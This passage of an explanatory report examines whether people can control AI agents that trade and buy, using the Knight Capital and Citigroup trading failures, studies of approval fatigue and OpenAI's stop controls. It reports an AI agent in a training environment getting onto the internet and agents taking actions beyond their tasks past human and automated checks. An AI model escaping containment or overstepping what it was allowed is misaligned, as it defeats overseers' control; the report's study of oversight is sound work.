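# Whether human operators can control AI agents that negotiate, trade and hire

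## Supervision and control: the terms

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that takes actions towards a goal without a person choosing each step. Companies use AI agents to agree prices, place orders, send payments, screen job applicants and manage staff. The operator is the person or firm that puts an AI agent to work and is expected to supervise it. The principal is the person or firm on whose behalf the agent acts. In a business, the operator and the principal are often the same company.

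A wholesaler might use an AI agent to buy packaging. The agent reads stock levels and suppliers' price lists and sends several hundred purchase offers an hour, all day. Once a supplier accepts an offer, the wholesaler has to take the goods and pay for them. Company policy names a purchasing manager as the person in charge, and the manager's screen has a pause button.

That manager has formal supervision, meaning a role that exists in a policy, a law or a screen prompt, whether or not the person in it can change what happens. Actual control is the ability to change or stop what the system does before it causes harm. The wholesaler is harmed when a supplier accepts a bad offer, which may be only a second or two after the offer goes out if the supplier also uses software. Pausing the agent in the afternoon prevents further losses but leaves the morning's orders standing. Legislators rely heavily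 on the formal role. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires people to oversee high-risk systems. Some legal writers call the control this role implies a legal fiction, meaning something the law treats as true for its own purposes although it may be false.

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) uses "supervision" for the whole activity and divides it into control and oversight. Control is operational and aims to prevent failures, and people either build it in beforehand or exercise it while the system runs. Oversight happens afterwards, or at the level of policy and governance, and aims to detect failures, repair them and discourage further ones. For example, a daily cap on the purchasing agent's spending is control, while a monthly audit of its orders is oversight. Oversight can prevent harm only through control, since an alarm for unusual orders is of little use if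 nobody can cancel them. Manheim and Homewood acknowledge that the distinction depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. An inspector at the end of a production line provides oversight if the system is the machines, but is one of the controls if the system is the whole factory, so management has to decide which description it is using.

### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms for a person's place in an automated process owe much to the debate over weapons. Human Rights Watch's 2012 report *Losing Humanity* sorted robotic weapons by the human's position relative to a loop of deciding and acting. A robot with a human in the loop can select targets and deliver force "only with a human command" (quoted in DiNapoli, 2026, *The End of the Loop*). A robot with a human on the loop acts by itself under an operator who can override it. A robot with a human out of the loop acts without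 any human input.

The wholesaler could use any of the three arrangements. If each offer waits at an approval step, where the system halts until a person agrees, the manager is in the loop. If offers go out without approval while the manager watches a feed and can step in, the manager is on the loop. If nobody is watching or able to step in, the manager is out of the loop.

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) summarises a taxonomy by Kevin Baum and Johann Laux, in which being in the loop differs in kind from being on it. A person in the loop is a necessary part of producing the output. A person on the loop is outside the normal process but can correct it. If a wholesaler's manager is in the loop and goes to lunch, offers pile up and nothing is bought, whereas if the manager is on the loop, the buying continues unwatched.

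Neither label determines how much the person can do. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) uses "trivial monitoring" for a set-up in which the human can halt the process but cannot otherwise affect its result. A manager with only a pause button is in that position. One who picks among three draft offers has more influence, and one who works out quantities and terms with the agent has more still. Trivial monitoring can still matter a great deal for safety, because sometimes stopping the process is enough. But the person has to be able to tell when to stop it. Human Rights Watch classed some weapons with a human on the loop as effectively out-of-the-loop because the supervision was so limited.

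Some writers also use the term "human over the loop" for a person who sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that this arrangement can handle large volumes, but the person learns of individual harm late.

### The four conditions

What a supervisor needs is easier to check than where the supervisor stands. In July 2026 Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer from the research institute Data & Society, set out four conditions for effective oversight of AI agents. They call them knowledge, observation, control and intervention. In plainer words, and for the purchasing agent, they are:

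- Knowledge of the system, including its limits and the ways it fails. The manager would have to know, say, that the agent sometimes confuses a price per carton with a price per pallet.
- Sight of its actions, which means the intermediate steps and the information behind them as well as the finished offer.
- Power to change them, for example by restricting the agent to certain suppliers, requiring confirmation above a certain sum, or forbidding some kinds of order altogether.
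- Time to step in, so that the manager can pause, redirect or reverse the work before errors compound.

Later sections judge each case by these four conditions, which are not independent of one another. Passi and Singh argue that people can step in effectively only if they already have enough knowledge, sight and power, and that the builders of the agents they observed mostly supply the means of stepping in and neglect knowledge and sight. Adding a confirmation prompt is much easier than designing a usable account of what the agent has just done. As an example of the promise that results, they cite OpenAI's 2025 announcement of an agent mode for ChatGPT, which told users "you're always in control" because the software asks permission before consequential actions and users can interrupt it.

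Their fieldwork took place in a computational biology laboratory, not in commerce. Biologists and computer scientists there were testing how well AI agents perform ordinary research tasks. In one test, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off, by averaging each fly's speed and then averaging across the group. Its figures fell within the accepted range, but when the team checked the steps of the run, they found that the agent had used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed.

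A purchasing agent could go wrong in much the same way, by placing an order that looks sensible but rests on a misread stock file. The laboratory team, though, examined runs after they had finished and could run the task again, whereas a buyer usually can't start over once a supplier has accepted the order. The fieldwork is therefore good evidence about the knowledge and sight that supervisors need, but weaker evidence about the time they need, which is probably the hardest condition to meet in commerce.

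### The arithmetic of review

Time is also the condition that is easiest to put numbers on. Suppose the purchasing agent makes 600 commitments an hour and a competent buyer needs two minutes to check one. The general sum is:

reviewers needed = commitments per hour × minutes per check × share checked ÷ 60

Checking all 600 commitments made in each hour of trading takes 1,200 minutes of work, or 20 reviewers working without a break. One reviewer can check 30 an hour, or 5%. The other 570 take effect before anyone has seen them.

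Having that one reviewer approve every offer does not solve the problem. The queue would grow by 570 offers an hour, and at the end of an eight-hour day 4,560 would be waiting, enough for nineteen working days of checking. The wholesaler can slow the agent to 30 offers an hour, which removes most of the reason for having it, or ask the reviewer to check each offer in six seconds. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that review becomes nominal once the volume of material persistently exceeds the reviewers' capacity, and that the remedy is to limit the flow. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a study for the Australian government, likewise warn that oversight can saturate faster than people can intervene. They add that an operator has no control beyond its own organisation. Hiring more reviewers would not fix this, because the wholesaler can pause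 its own agent but not the supplier's.

Two minutes may also be too little time for a review. Passi and Singh describe a system of five AI agents that answered one trivia question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages, producing a log of 7,230 words, which would take half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. If each commitment took that long to review, the wholesaler would need 300 reviewers. An order for cartons should produce a shorter log, but a two-minute check depends on someone having designed a record that can be read in that time.

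How much a 5% check achieves depends on the kind of error. If one commitment in a hundred is bad, the agent makes six bad ones an hour, and a random sample will catch one about every three hours, after about nineteen others have gone through. This is useful as oversight, because a single bad order can expose a fault that repeats, but it is weak as control. The wholesaler could protect more of the money by reviewing the largest orders instead. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends layering of this sort, with human approval above a set value and monitoring below it. However, reviewing the largest orders would miss a $5 overcharge on each of 570 small orders, which costs $2,850 an hour.

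These calculations assume that a reviewer who looks at a bad offer will notice it. The most direct evidence against this assumption comes from programming. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used a coding agent that asked them to approve its commands. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each offer would reach the fiftieth in an hour and forty minutes.

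Anthropic was arguing for its own automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands, and the testers had none of their own code or money at risk. People guarding their own firm's budget might do better. More hopefully, the same source reports that users reject 39% of the plans an agent proposes, compared with only 3% of individual permission requests. Plans may just contain more to object to, but the difference suggests that the purchasing manager would do more good by examining a weekly buying plan than by clicking through offers.

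Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing automated systems gradually wears down the skills that oversight needs, a problem that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 as an irony of automation. For example, a buyer who has not negotiated for two years may no longer know what a carton should cost. The paper is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from coding and writing, so it remains unclear how fast buyers lose these skills.

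One option is to do the human work before the agent acts. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, propose that the principal write down the rules, constraints and values under which the agent operates, and when it must hand a matter back to a person. The principal then inspects the results and revises the rules. The closest equivalent in commerce is a mandate, a record made in advance of what an AI agent is authorized to spend or agree to. A mandate takes no longer to write for an agent that makes 600 commitments an hour than for one that makes six. But it covers only what its author thought of, and the agent may misapply it.

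### Meaningful human control

If control does not require a person to approve each act, it needs some other test. The phrase "meaningful human control" entered the weapons debate in the early 2010s, largely through the British organisation Article 36, according to *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* (Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues, 2024). Supporters of the phrase thought that a person who presses a "fire" button whenever a computer prompts it, without understanding the situation, has no meaningful control. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) set out two necessary conditions for such control, which it named tracking and tracing.

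Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. The test is whether the system would have behaved differently if the reasons or the facts had been different. Good results do not establish that a system tracks reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies very well but relied on the snow in the background of the wolf pictures.

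The wholesaler buys cartons because it has goods to ship. If a large customer cancels, that reason disappears, and an agent that tracks it will stop buying. An agent that follows only a reorder level in a spreadsheet will keep buying, even though the two agents would have looked identical for months before the cancellation. Reasons also differ in scope. Baum and colleagues distinguish proximal reasons, which are close to the single act, from distal ones such as plans, values and commitments. A purchasing agent that gets the lowest price on every order might still defeat the plan the orders were meant to serve if it squeezes the one supplier that delivers in a crisis.

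Tracing means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system both understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and accepts that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case where nobody meets this condition, because the programmers know a machine's limits but assume that its use is somebody else's responsibility, and the commanders accept the responsibility but overestimate the machine. At the wholesaler, the software vendor's engineers might know about the confusion between cartons and pallets while the manager who signs for the agent's purchases does not. Tracing would require the vendor to tell the manager, and the manager to have the training to see what the problem implies.

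This account allows for control at a distance, which suits fast systems. It does not require the purposes to be good, so an agent that a dishonest firm sets up to cheat its suppliers could pass both tests. It also does not specify whose reasons count, and the wholesaler's owners, its purchasing manager and a competition regulator might each give a different answer.

### Moral crumple zones and liability sponges

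When tracing fails, somebody usually gets the blame anyway. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person close to the system who takes responsibility for its failure despite having had limited control over it. This protects the technology and the organisation around it at that person's expense. "Liability sponge" is a closely related term for someone who absorbs liability in this way. Either can come about by accident or by design.

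Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the level of cooling water in the steam generator tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They believed there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. Elish does not deny that the operators made the accident worse, but objects that the blame passed over the people who had designed the control room and the managers who had tolerated faulty filters for weeks.

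The wholesaler could create the same position by adding one line, "reviews all purchase offers", to a clerk's job description. Suppose the agent orders ten times the usual stock and the clerk approves it. If the clerk had two minutes and could see the normal quantity beside the new one, the approval was an ordinary mistake and the clerk should answer for it. If the clerk had six seconds and a screen that showed only a price, most of the responsibility lies with whoever chose the pace and the screen.

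## Knight Capital: stopping a runaway trading system

On 1 August 2012, faulty order software at the American stockbroker Knight Capital traded for 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. Knight's staff noticed the problem as soon as the market opened, but the software kept trading while they looked for the cause. The software was ordinary code with no AI, and Knight maintained it itself, so its staff were, if anything, better placed to find the fault than the operator of an AI agent would be. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order with which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled its case against the firm. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

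### Old code on the eighth server

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. It sent many of its orders to the exchanges through a program called SMARS. SMARS received a "parent" order, such as a retail customer's order to buy 1,000 shares, and sent one or more smaller "child" orders to wherever the shares were available. The New York Stock Exchange was due to open a new programme for retail orders on 1 August, and Knight wrote new code so that SMARS could take part.

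Knight intended this code to replace an old function called Power Peg, which it had stopped using in 2003 but had left on its servers. To switch on the new function, the programmers reused a flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once switched on Power Peg. When Power Peg was in use, a counter added up the shares traded and stopped the child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the program and did not retest Power Peg. From then on, Power Peg would keep sending child orders indefinitely if activated.

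Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July. SMARS ran on eight servers, and a technician missed one. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. Orders carrying the flag would now activate the new function on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

The first signs of trouble came at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, as SMARS processed some customers' orders for early trading. An internal system began sending emails that named SMARS and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". A group of Knight staff received 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. In hindsight, the wording almost identified the fault, but it may have meant little to anyone who had never heard of Power Peg, a function Knight had retired nine years earlier.

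### What the staff did

When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server started sending child orders and did not stop. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete, but that information never reached SMARS. To fill customers' 212 parent orders, SMARS sent more than 4 million orders, according to an SEC press release (2013). The settlement order refers instead to "millions" of orders that led to 4 million executions, or completed trades, which is nearly 19,000 trades for each parent order.

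Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies that it had not meant to buy. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares in another 74 companies short, which meant it had to obtain shares it had sold but did not own. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up over half the volume.

When the market opened, senior staff noticed large positions building up in the "33 Account". Knight used this account to temporarily hold positions from several sources, including trades that its systems could not match to a customer's order, so the staff could not quickly tell where these positions came from. Their main monitoring tool, PMON, showed positions only after the trades had happened. It raised no automatic alerts and did not display the limits that applied, so whoever was watching had to know them already. It also lagged when volume was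 high, and its figures were inaccurate that morning.

The technology team tried to repair SMARS while it was still trading. In one attempt they uninstalled the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly. This made matters worse, because customers' orders were still arriving with the flag, and without the new code the flag activated Power Peg on those servers too. Undoing the latest change is a natural first response when software misbehaves, and it would probably have been right if the new code had been at fault, but the problem was a server that had never received it.

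Knowledge was the first of the four conditions for effective oversight to fail, because nobody realised that the old code was still live. Sight failed next, because staff could see a total but not its source. They had some power to stop SMARS, and trading eventually ended, but Knight had given its technologists no guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. SMARS alone accounted for at least 1% of all US share trading, so an employee acting alone would have found it hard to decide to cut it off before anyone understood the problem.

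### The exposure formula

The loss from a runaway system depends on how fast it does damage and how long it runs:

loss ≈ rate of loss × (time to notice + time to diagnose + time to stop)

Knight's system sent 4 million orders and lost $460 million in 45 minutes, an average of about 1,500 orders and $170,000 a second. The table applies these averages to shorter periods and also includes the wholesaler's purchasing agent, which sends 600 offers an hour.

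| Time until the system stops | Knight's orders | Knight's loss | Wholesaler's offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 89,000 | $10 million | 10 |
| 5 minutes | 440,000 | $51 million | 50 |
| 15 minutes | 1.3 million | $153 million | 150 |
| 45 minutes | 4 million | $460 million | 450 |

The dollar figures are rough because Knight did not lose money at a steady rate. Popper (2012), in *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million*, a New York Times report from the following day, wrote that the losses appeared to come from the unwinding. Knight's buying had pushed share prices up, and it then had to sell the shares back at lower prices. A smaller holding would have moved prices less, both when Knight bought and when it sold, so the first minute probably cost Knight less than $10 million. Removing the new code from the seven good servers also exposed more orders to the fault partway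 through, and the SEC's order does not include the time of that step.

Even so, the formula shows that the expensive delay was in diagnosis. Noticing the problem took very little time, since senior staff saw the positions at the opening, and if somebody had acted on the emails before 9:30, Knight would not yet have been losing money. Diagnosis was expensive only because Knight kept trading until it was finished. If a firm disconnects first and investigates afterwards, the time spent on diagnosis no longer adds to the trading loss, though the firm loses some business whenever the alarm is false.

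### The market access rule

A rule that should have limited the damage was already in force. In November 2010, the SEC had adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, for brokers with direct access to the exchanges. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires controls "reasonably designed" to prevent the entry of orders that exceed pre-set credit or capital thresholds, both for each customer and for the broker itself. Brokers must also have controls against erroneous and duplicate orders and regularly review the whole system. The chief executive must certify each year that it complies. In its release adopting the rule, available on GovInfo, the SEC added that the controls had to be under the broker's "direct and exclusive" control.

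The word "entry" means that the rule requires a control that stops an order before it reaches the market, whereas PMON reported what had already happened. Knight had checks in its customer interface and its order management system, but the fault arose downstream of them, in SMARS. Knight had no adequate check on orders leaving SMARS, such as a comparison with the orders that had entered it. One control did limit an order's price to within 9.5% of the best price in the market, but it did not cover orders that arrived before the opening for the opening auction, which included the 212 parent orders.

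The 33 Account had a $2 million limit on its gross position, which counts purchases and short sales together instead of offsetting them. Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop trading. By the end of the 45 minutes, the unwanted positions came to $6.65 billion gross, an average of about $2.5 million a second. At that pace, an automatic stop at $2 million would have acted in under a second. If the positions had built up at a tenth of that pace at first, it would have taken about eight seconds.

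A firm-wide limit as low as $2 million might have interrupted legitimate business, but a gross limit of $100 million would still have stopped SMARS after about 40 seconds, with a loss of perhaps $7 million at the average rate. Such a limit works without anyone knowing about Power Peg or the missed server, because it only compares a running total with a set figure. A person watching PMON had to wait for a delayed display, remember the limit, decide whether the excess was a real problem and find someone willing to act. An automatic capital limit, like a daily cap on the purchasing agent's spending, is a hard block. It stops the action whatever the user wants, while a soft block is a warning that the user can dismiss.

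The limit also has to apply to the right quantity. Knight's purchases and short sales nearly cancelled out, leaving a net position of about $350 million. If Knight had set its $100 million limit on the net position, and the positions had grown steadily, SMARS would have run for almost 13 minutes before reaching it. The limit should also count unfilled orders, which Knight's existing position limits for its trading groups did not do.

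Automatic limits can fail too. Power Peg's counter was an automatic stop, and Knight had disabled it seven years earlier without noticing. The firm did know how to build a working one, since another of its trading groups had some strategies that shut down automatically when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits.

Before the rule took effect, Knight reviewed its own controls and concluded that it complied. According to the SEC, Knight mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without asking what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In October 2011 another desk traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not look for problems elsewhere. In March 2012 its chief executive certified that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule, but not that its controls did comply. The SEC accepted that this was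 a drafting error and that he believed the controls were compliant. Despite this formal supervision by the chief executive, Knight had no controls to check orders between SMARS and the exchanges.

The law firm WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* points out that the rule gives no figure for an appropriate threshold and that the SEC had not issued formal guidance on it. That might excuse a badly chosen limit, but it is a poor excuse for one that could not stop an order.

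This was the SEC's first enforcement action under the rule. Knight paid a $12 million penalty, under 3% of what it had lost, and had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The order was against the firm alone. It mentions the technician who missed the eighth server, but the SEC faulted Knight for having no procedure that required a second person to check. The SEC did not make the technician a moral crumple zone, in Elish's sense, though they were an obvious candidate.

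### Stop controls

After Knight's losses, trading firms and exchanges discussed "kill switches" that would let an exchange cut off a broker whose system had malfunctioned. AI companies now have their own stop controls. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes how the company contains its most advanced models, including a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. The system covers the company's research work, such as training and testing models, according to a separate OpenAI page, *Control Room*.

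凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Control Room stops a running job. The job has to keep requesting permission to use the model, and once somebody orders a stop, the system refuses the next request. Stopping can take up to 35 seconds because the software briefly stores recent permissions instead of checking each one afresh. OpenAI is trying to shorten this delay. If Control Room itself breaks down, the system refuses all requests until it is working again. Knight's SMARS, by contrast, kept trading however far behind PMON fell. OpenAI has separate arrangements for the services it sells to customers, so a business cannot tell from the 35-second figure how quickly it could halt a purchasing agent built on an OpenAI model.

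How fast a stop control needs to be depends on the system it has to stop. At its average rates, Knight's system would have sent about 52,000 orders and lost about $6 million in 35 seconds. The wholesaler's agent would send about six offers in that time.

The 35 seconds also covers only the last term of the formula. The other terms can be large, as an incident at OpenAI two months earlier shows. On 20 September 2026 an AI agent in a closed training environment got through to the internet. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an alert fired about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful query and that an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically but did not, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. If the employee had started a 35-second stop when acknowledging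 the alert, the total would have fallen from roughly 160 minutes to about 16, nearly all of it spent noticing the problem.

American legislators have proposed making such controls compulsory. One bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow down or shut down a dangerous system. Experts quoted in press coverage doubt that a switch is enough, partly because large models run in many data centres and a company may not control all of them. A California executive order of September 2026 directs officials to advance a kill switch and to check regularly that it works. Knight's counter and OpenAI's automatic stop both failed, which is a good reason for regular checks.

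Stopping a system does not undo what it has already done. When SMARS stopped, Knight still held billions of dollars of unwanted shares, which it had to sell at whatever prices it could get. It also owed delivery of shares it had sold short without making the legally required arrangements to borrow them. Other investors had traded at distorted prices, which helped some and hurt others.

Exchanges can cancel, or "break", clearly erroneous trades, but only under set rules. For a share priced at $25 or less, the trade had to be at least 10% away from a reference price. Mary Schapiro, who then chaired the SEC, declined to go beyond those rules for Knight. Financial Planning's *Schapiro* reported that she saw "not a good reason to socialize the losses" across the market. The people who traded with Knight had done so in good faith, and cancelling the trades would have moved Knight's loss onto them.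 Knight's shareholders lost 70% of their equity, and a group of financial firms led by Jefferies rescued the company.

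## Citigroup: a trader who clicked past 711 warnings

Knight's software sent its runaway orders without human approval, but at Citigroup, ten years later, a person had to approve the order and did. On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup Global Markets, the bank's London-based broker, meant to sell $58 million of European shares but entered an order for $444 billion by mistake. Automatic limits stopped most of it, but the firm still sold $1.4 billion of shares in 14 minutes. Two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), fined the firm. The fullest accounts are the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024).

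### How $58 million became $444 billion

A client wanted to sell futures on the MSCI World Index, contracts whose value follows share prices around the world. The trader set out to sell a basket of European shares to offset part of the risk Citigroup was taking on. It was a bank holiday in Britain, and a spreadsheet tool for building such baskets was unavailable, so the trader typed the order straight into the order management system, PTE.

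PTE accepted either a sum of money or a number of units of an index. The trader typed 58 million into the box for units. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the basket came to $444 billion, spread over 349 stocks in 13 countries.

The trader did check the total, but in a field that took the index price from an outside data feed. The feed was down and PTE used a price of −1 instead, so the field showed −58,000,000. According to the FCA, the trader expected to see this number. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

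### Two approval steps

At 08:56, PTE opened a window headed "Trade Limit Warning". It contained 711 messages, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. The PRA counted 65 hard blocks among the 711, and the rest were soft blocks. The window had two buttons, "Cancel all" and "Override soft warnings". The trader clicked "Override soft warnings" without scrolling down.

Reading the whole list at three seconds a line would have taken about 36 minutes. The orders began to reach Citigroup's trading algorithm at 08:56:40, so the trader spent at most 40 seconds on this window and the next combined.

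Reading further might not have helped much. Most of the messages reported that an order for a single share exceeded $50 million, or 30% of that share's average daily trading. Only one soft block, at the bottom of the list, dealt with the value of the whole basket, and it read "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found". The number of messages was a better clue, because a basket of $58 million spread over 349 shares averages about $166,000 an order, far below $50 million. One line at the top giving the number of warnings and the total value would have been more useful than the list.

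Traders also had reason to treat the window as routine. After a smaller incident on the same desk in November 2020, a trader said the window appeared frequently because of problems with market data and price limits. Three months earlier, Citigroup's internal auditors had reported that nobody was monitoring whether traders were overriding soft blocks in PTE appropriately.

PTE then showed a second window, "Final Trade Confirmation". This one was short and accurate, giving the number of orders still in the basket (291) and their total value (about $196 billion). The total was more than 3,000 times what the trader intended to sell, but the trader clicked "OK".

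The design of the first window largely explains the first click but not the second, for which neither regulator gives a reason. Most likely, the trader thought they had already checked the size and took the window for a formality.

### What stopped the orders

The table follows the basket through Citigroup's systems, using the FCA's rounded figures, which do not add up exactly.

| Stage | Orders | Value |
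|---|---|---|
| Basket the trader entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks in PTE stopped | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system refused | 7 | $7 billion |
| The trading algorithm received | 284 | $189 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| No control suspended | 42 | $24.6 billion |

In London, the hard blocks rejected any order in a single stock above $2 billion or 200 million shares, but nothing limited the basket as a whole. Citigroup's New York desk had had a hard block on total basket value since May 2013, and by 2022 the limit was $4 billion. The same limit in London would have cancelled the entire basket before any of it reached the market. Citigroup added a basket limit in London eleven days after the incident, and also cut the limit for a single stock from $2 billion to $250 million.

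Even a $4 billion limit can let large errors through. If the trader had meant to sell $500,000 of shares and made the same slip, the basket would have come to about $3.8 billion and passed. A hard block has to be set above the largest trade the desk might legitimately make, so catching smaller mistakes still depends on soft blocks and people.

The algorithm also limited the damage, although it was designed to get a good average price. It split each order into small pieces to sell over the rest of the day. Sales averaged about $1.7 million a second, slow enough for somebody to step in.

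At 09:07 the trader opened a separate risk screen to check that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade. They expected it to show that Citigroup would gain if share prices rose, with an exposure of $1.075 billion. Instead it showed an $800 million exposure in the opposite direction, growing quickly and concentrated in European shares. The trader went back to PTE, found the mistake and, after several attempts, cancelled the order at 09:10:30.

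Before trading began, the only controls that stopped anything were those the trader could not override. The trader approved everything else, but caught the error ten minutes later without a prompt, having had a definite expectation of what the risk screen should show and seen something different. People who are poor at approving actions in advance can still be useful supervisors if they have an independent view of the result and the harm builds up slowly enough.

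### The teams on watch

Citigroup also had two teams monitoring trading in real time. The team responsible for the firm's own algorithmic orders was on scheduled leave, and at 08:48 it had handed over to a desk that normally monitored outside clients' orders. Within six seconds of the first order's arrival, that desk's monitoring system showed 284 alerts, one for each order above $25 million. The desk did not escalate them. When an index of European shares outside Britain fell by just over 4% in five minutes, the desk called colleagues and checked newswires to find out why, but did not at first connect the fall with a Citigroup order.

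The second team's system filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled, and followed up four hours later when nobody had replied. Knight's costly delay was in diagnosing its problem, whereas at Citigroup more than ten of the 14 minutes passed before anyone noticed that the firm had one.

Citigroup lost $48 million in the incident. The FCA fined it £27.8 million and the PRA £33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling. It was the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the PRA. Both regulators acted only against the firm, not the trader. The PRA called the trader's error the immediate cause but held that the firm's controls, which it had criticised for years, should have stopped the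 basket.

### What an approval rate measures

Many AI agents ask permission much as PTE does, with a prompt before each consequential step. The best figures on how people respond come from coding. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, reject 3% of permission prompts. They therefore approve 97%, up from the 93% given earlier in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The company calls the underlying problem approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Many users also skip some or all of the prompts. As of June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that approves some commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

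A 97% approval rate does not by itself show that review is careless. Suppose ten of an AI agent's 1,000 requests are dangerous. A careful reviewer who rejects those ten, and another 20 out of caution, approves 97%. A reviewer who rejects 3% at random has the same approval rate but will usually let all ten dangerous requests through. Telling the two reviewers apart requires knowing which requests were dangerous. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. Its stronger evidence is the experiment in which testers approved most of the planted commands.

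Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, ran a test closer to everyday commerce. In it, 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervised a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and purchases. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks participants had set and seven went beyond them. People who had to decide on every action allowed 94% of the necessary ones and 40% of the others. Their overall approval rate works out at about 73%, which doesn't show how much worse they did on the unnecessary actions. About a third of them let the agent buy a $25 airport lounge pass they hadn't asked for.

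Yan let another group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, including spending money, by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and 31 of the 35 people chose it for money. In effect, they preferred a soft block, which they could override, to a hard one. When the prompts came, they approved 67% of the actions that went beyond the task, although they saw far fewer prompts than the people who decided on everything. Reducing the number of prompts therefore may not make people review each one more carefully. The groups also rated their level of control similarly, so a user's sense of being in control is poor evidence of actual control. As in Anthropic's experiment, no real money was at stake.

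Surveys suggest that careful people check some things closely and not others. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, adds that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

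Prompts can also leave out information the user needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to proceed without asking. In 31, the user approved a prompt that showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For instance, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine whatever the script contains. Citigroup's soft block on the whole basket had a similar flaw because its message left out the basket's value.

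The comparison between Citigroup and AI agents has limits. Programmers can often undo a bad change, so they have more reason than a trader to approve quickly. On the other hand, Citigroup's trader was checking their own order and knew what it should have been. A manager approving an AI agent's purchase may have no figure in mind, so they would probably find an error harder to spot.

Interrupting an AI agent is a counterpart to the trader's second look. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often. That may be a sensible way to supervise when there is time to interrupt, but a purchase that becomes binding in two seconds leaves no time.

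Replacing the human approver with an automated one helps, but the automated one also misjudges some actions. In Anthropic's earlier tests, its automated check let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped. The company said the check was no substitute for careful human review where the stakes are high. A cap on total spending, like the one Knight lacked, doesn't require judging each action.

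### The EU's rules on algorithmic trading

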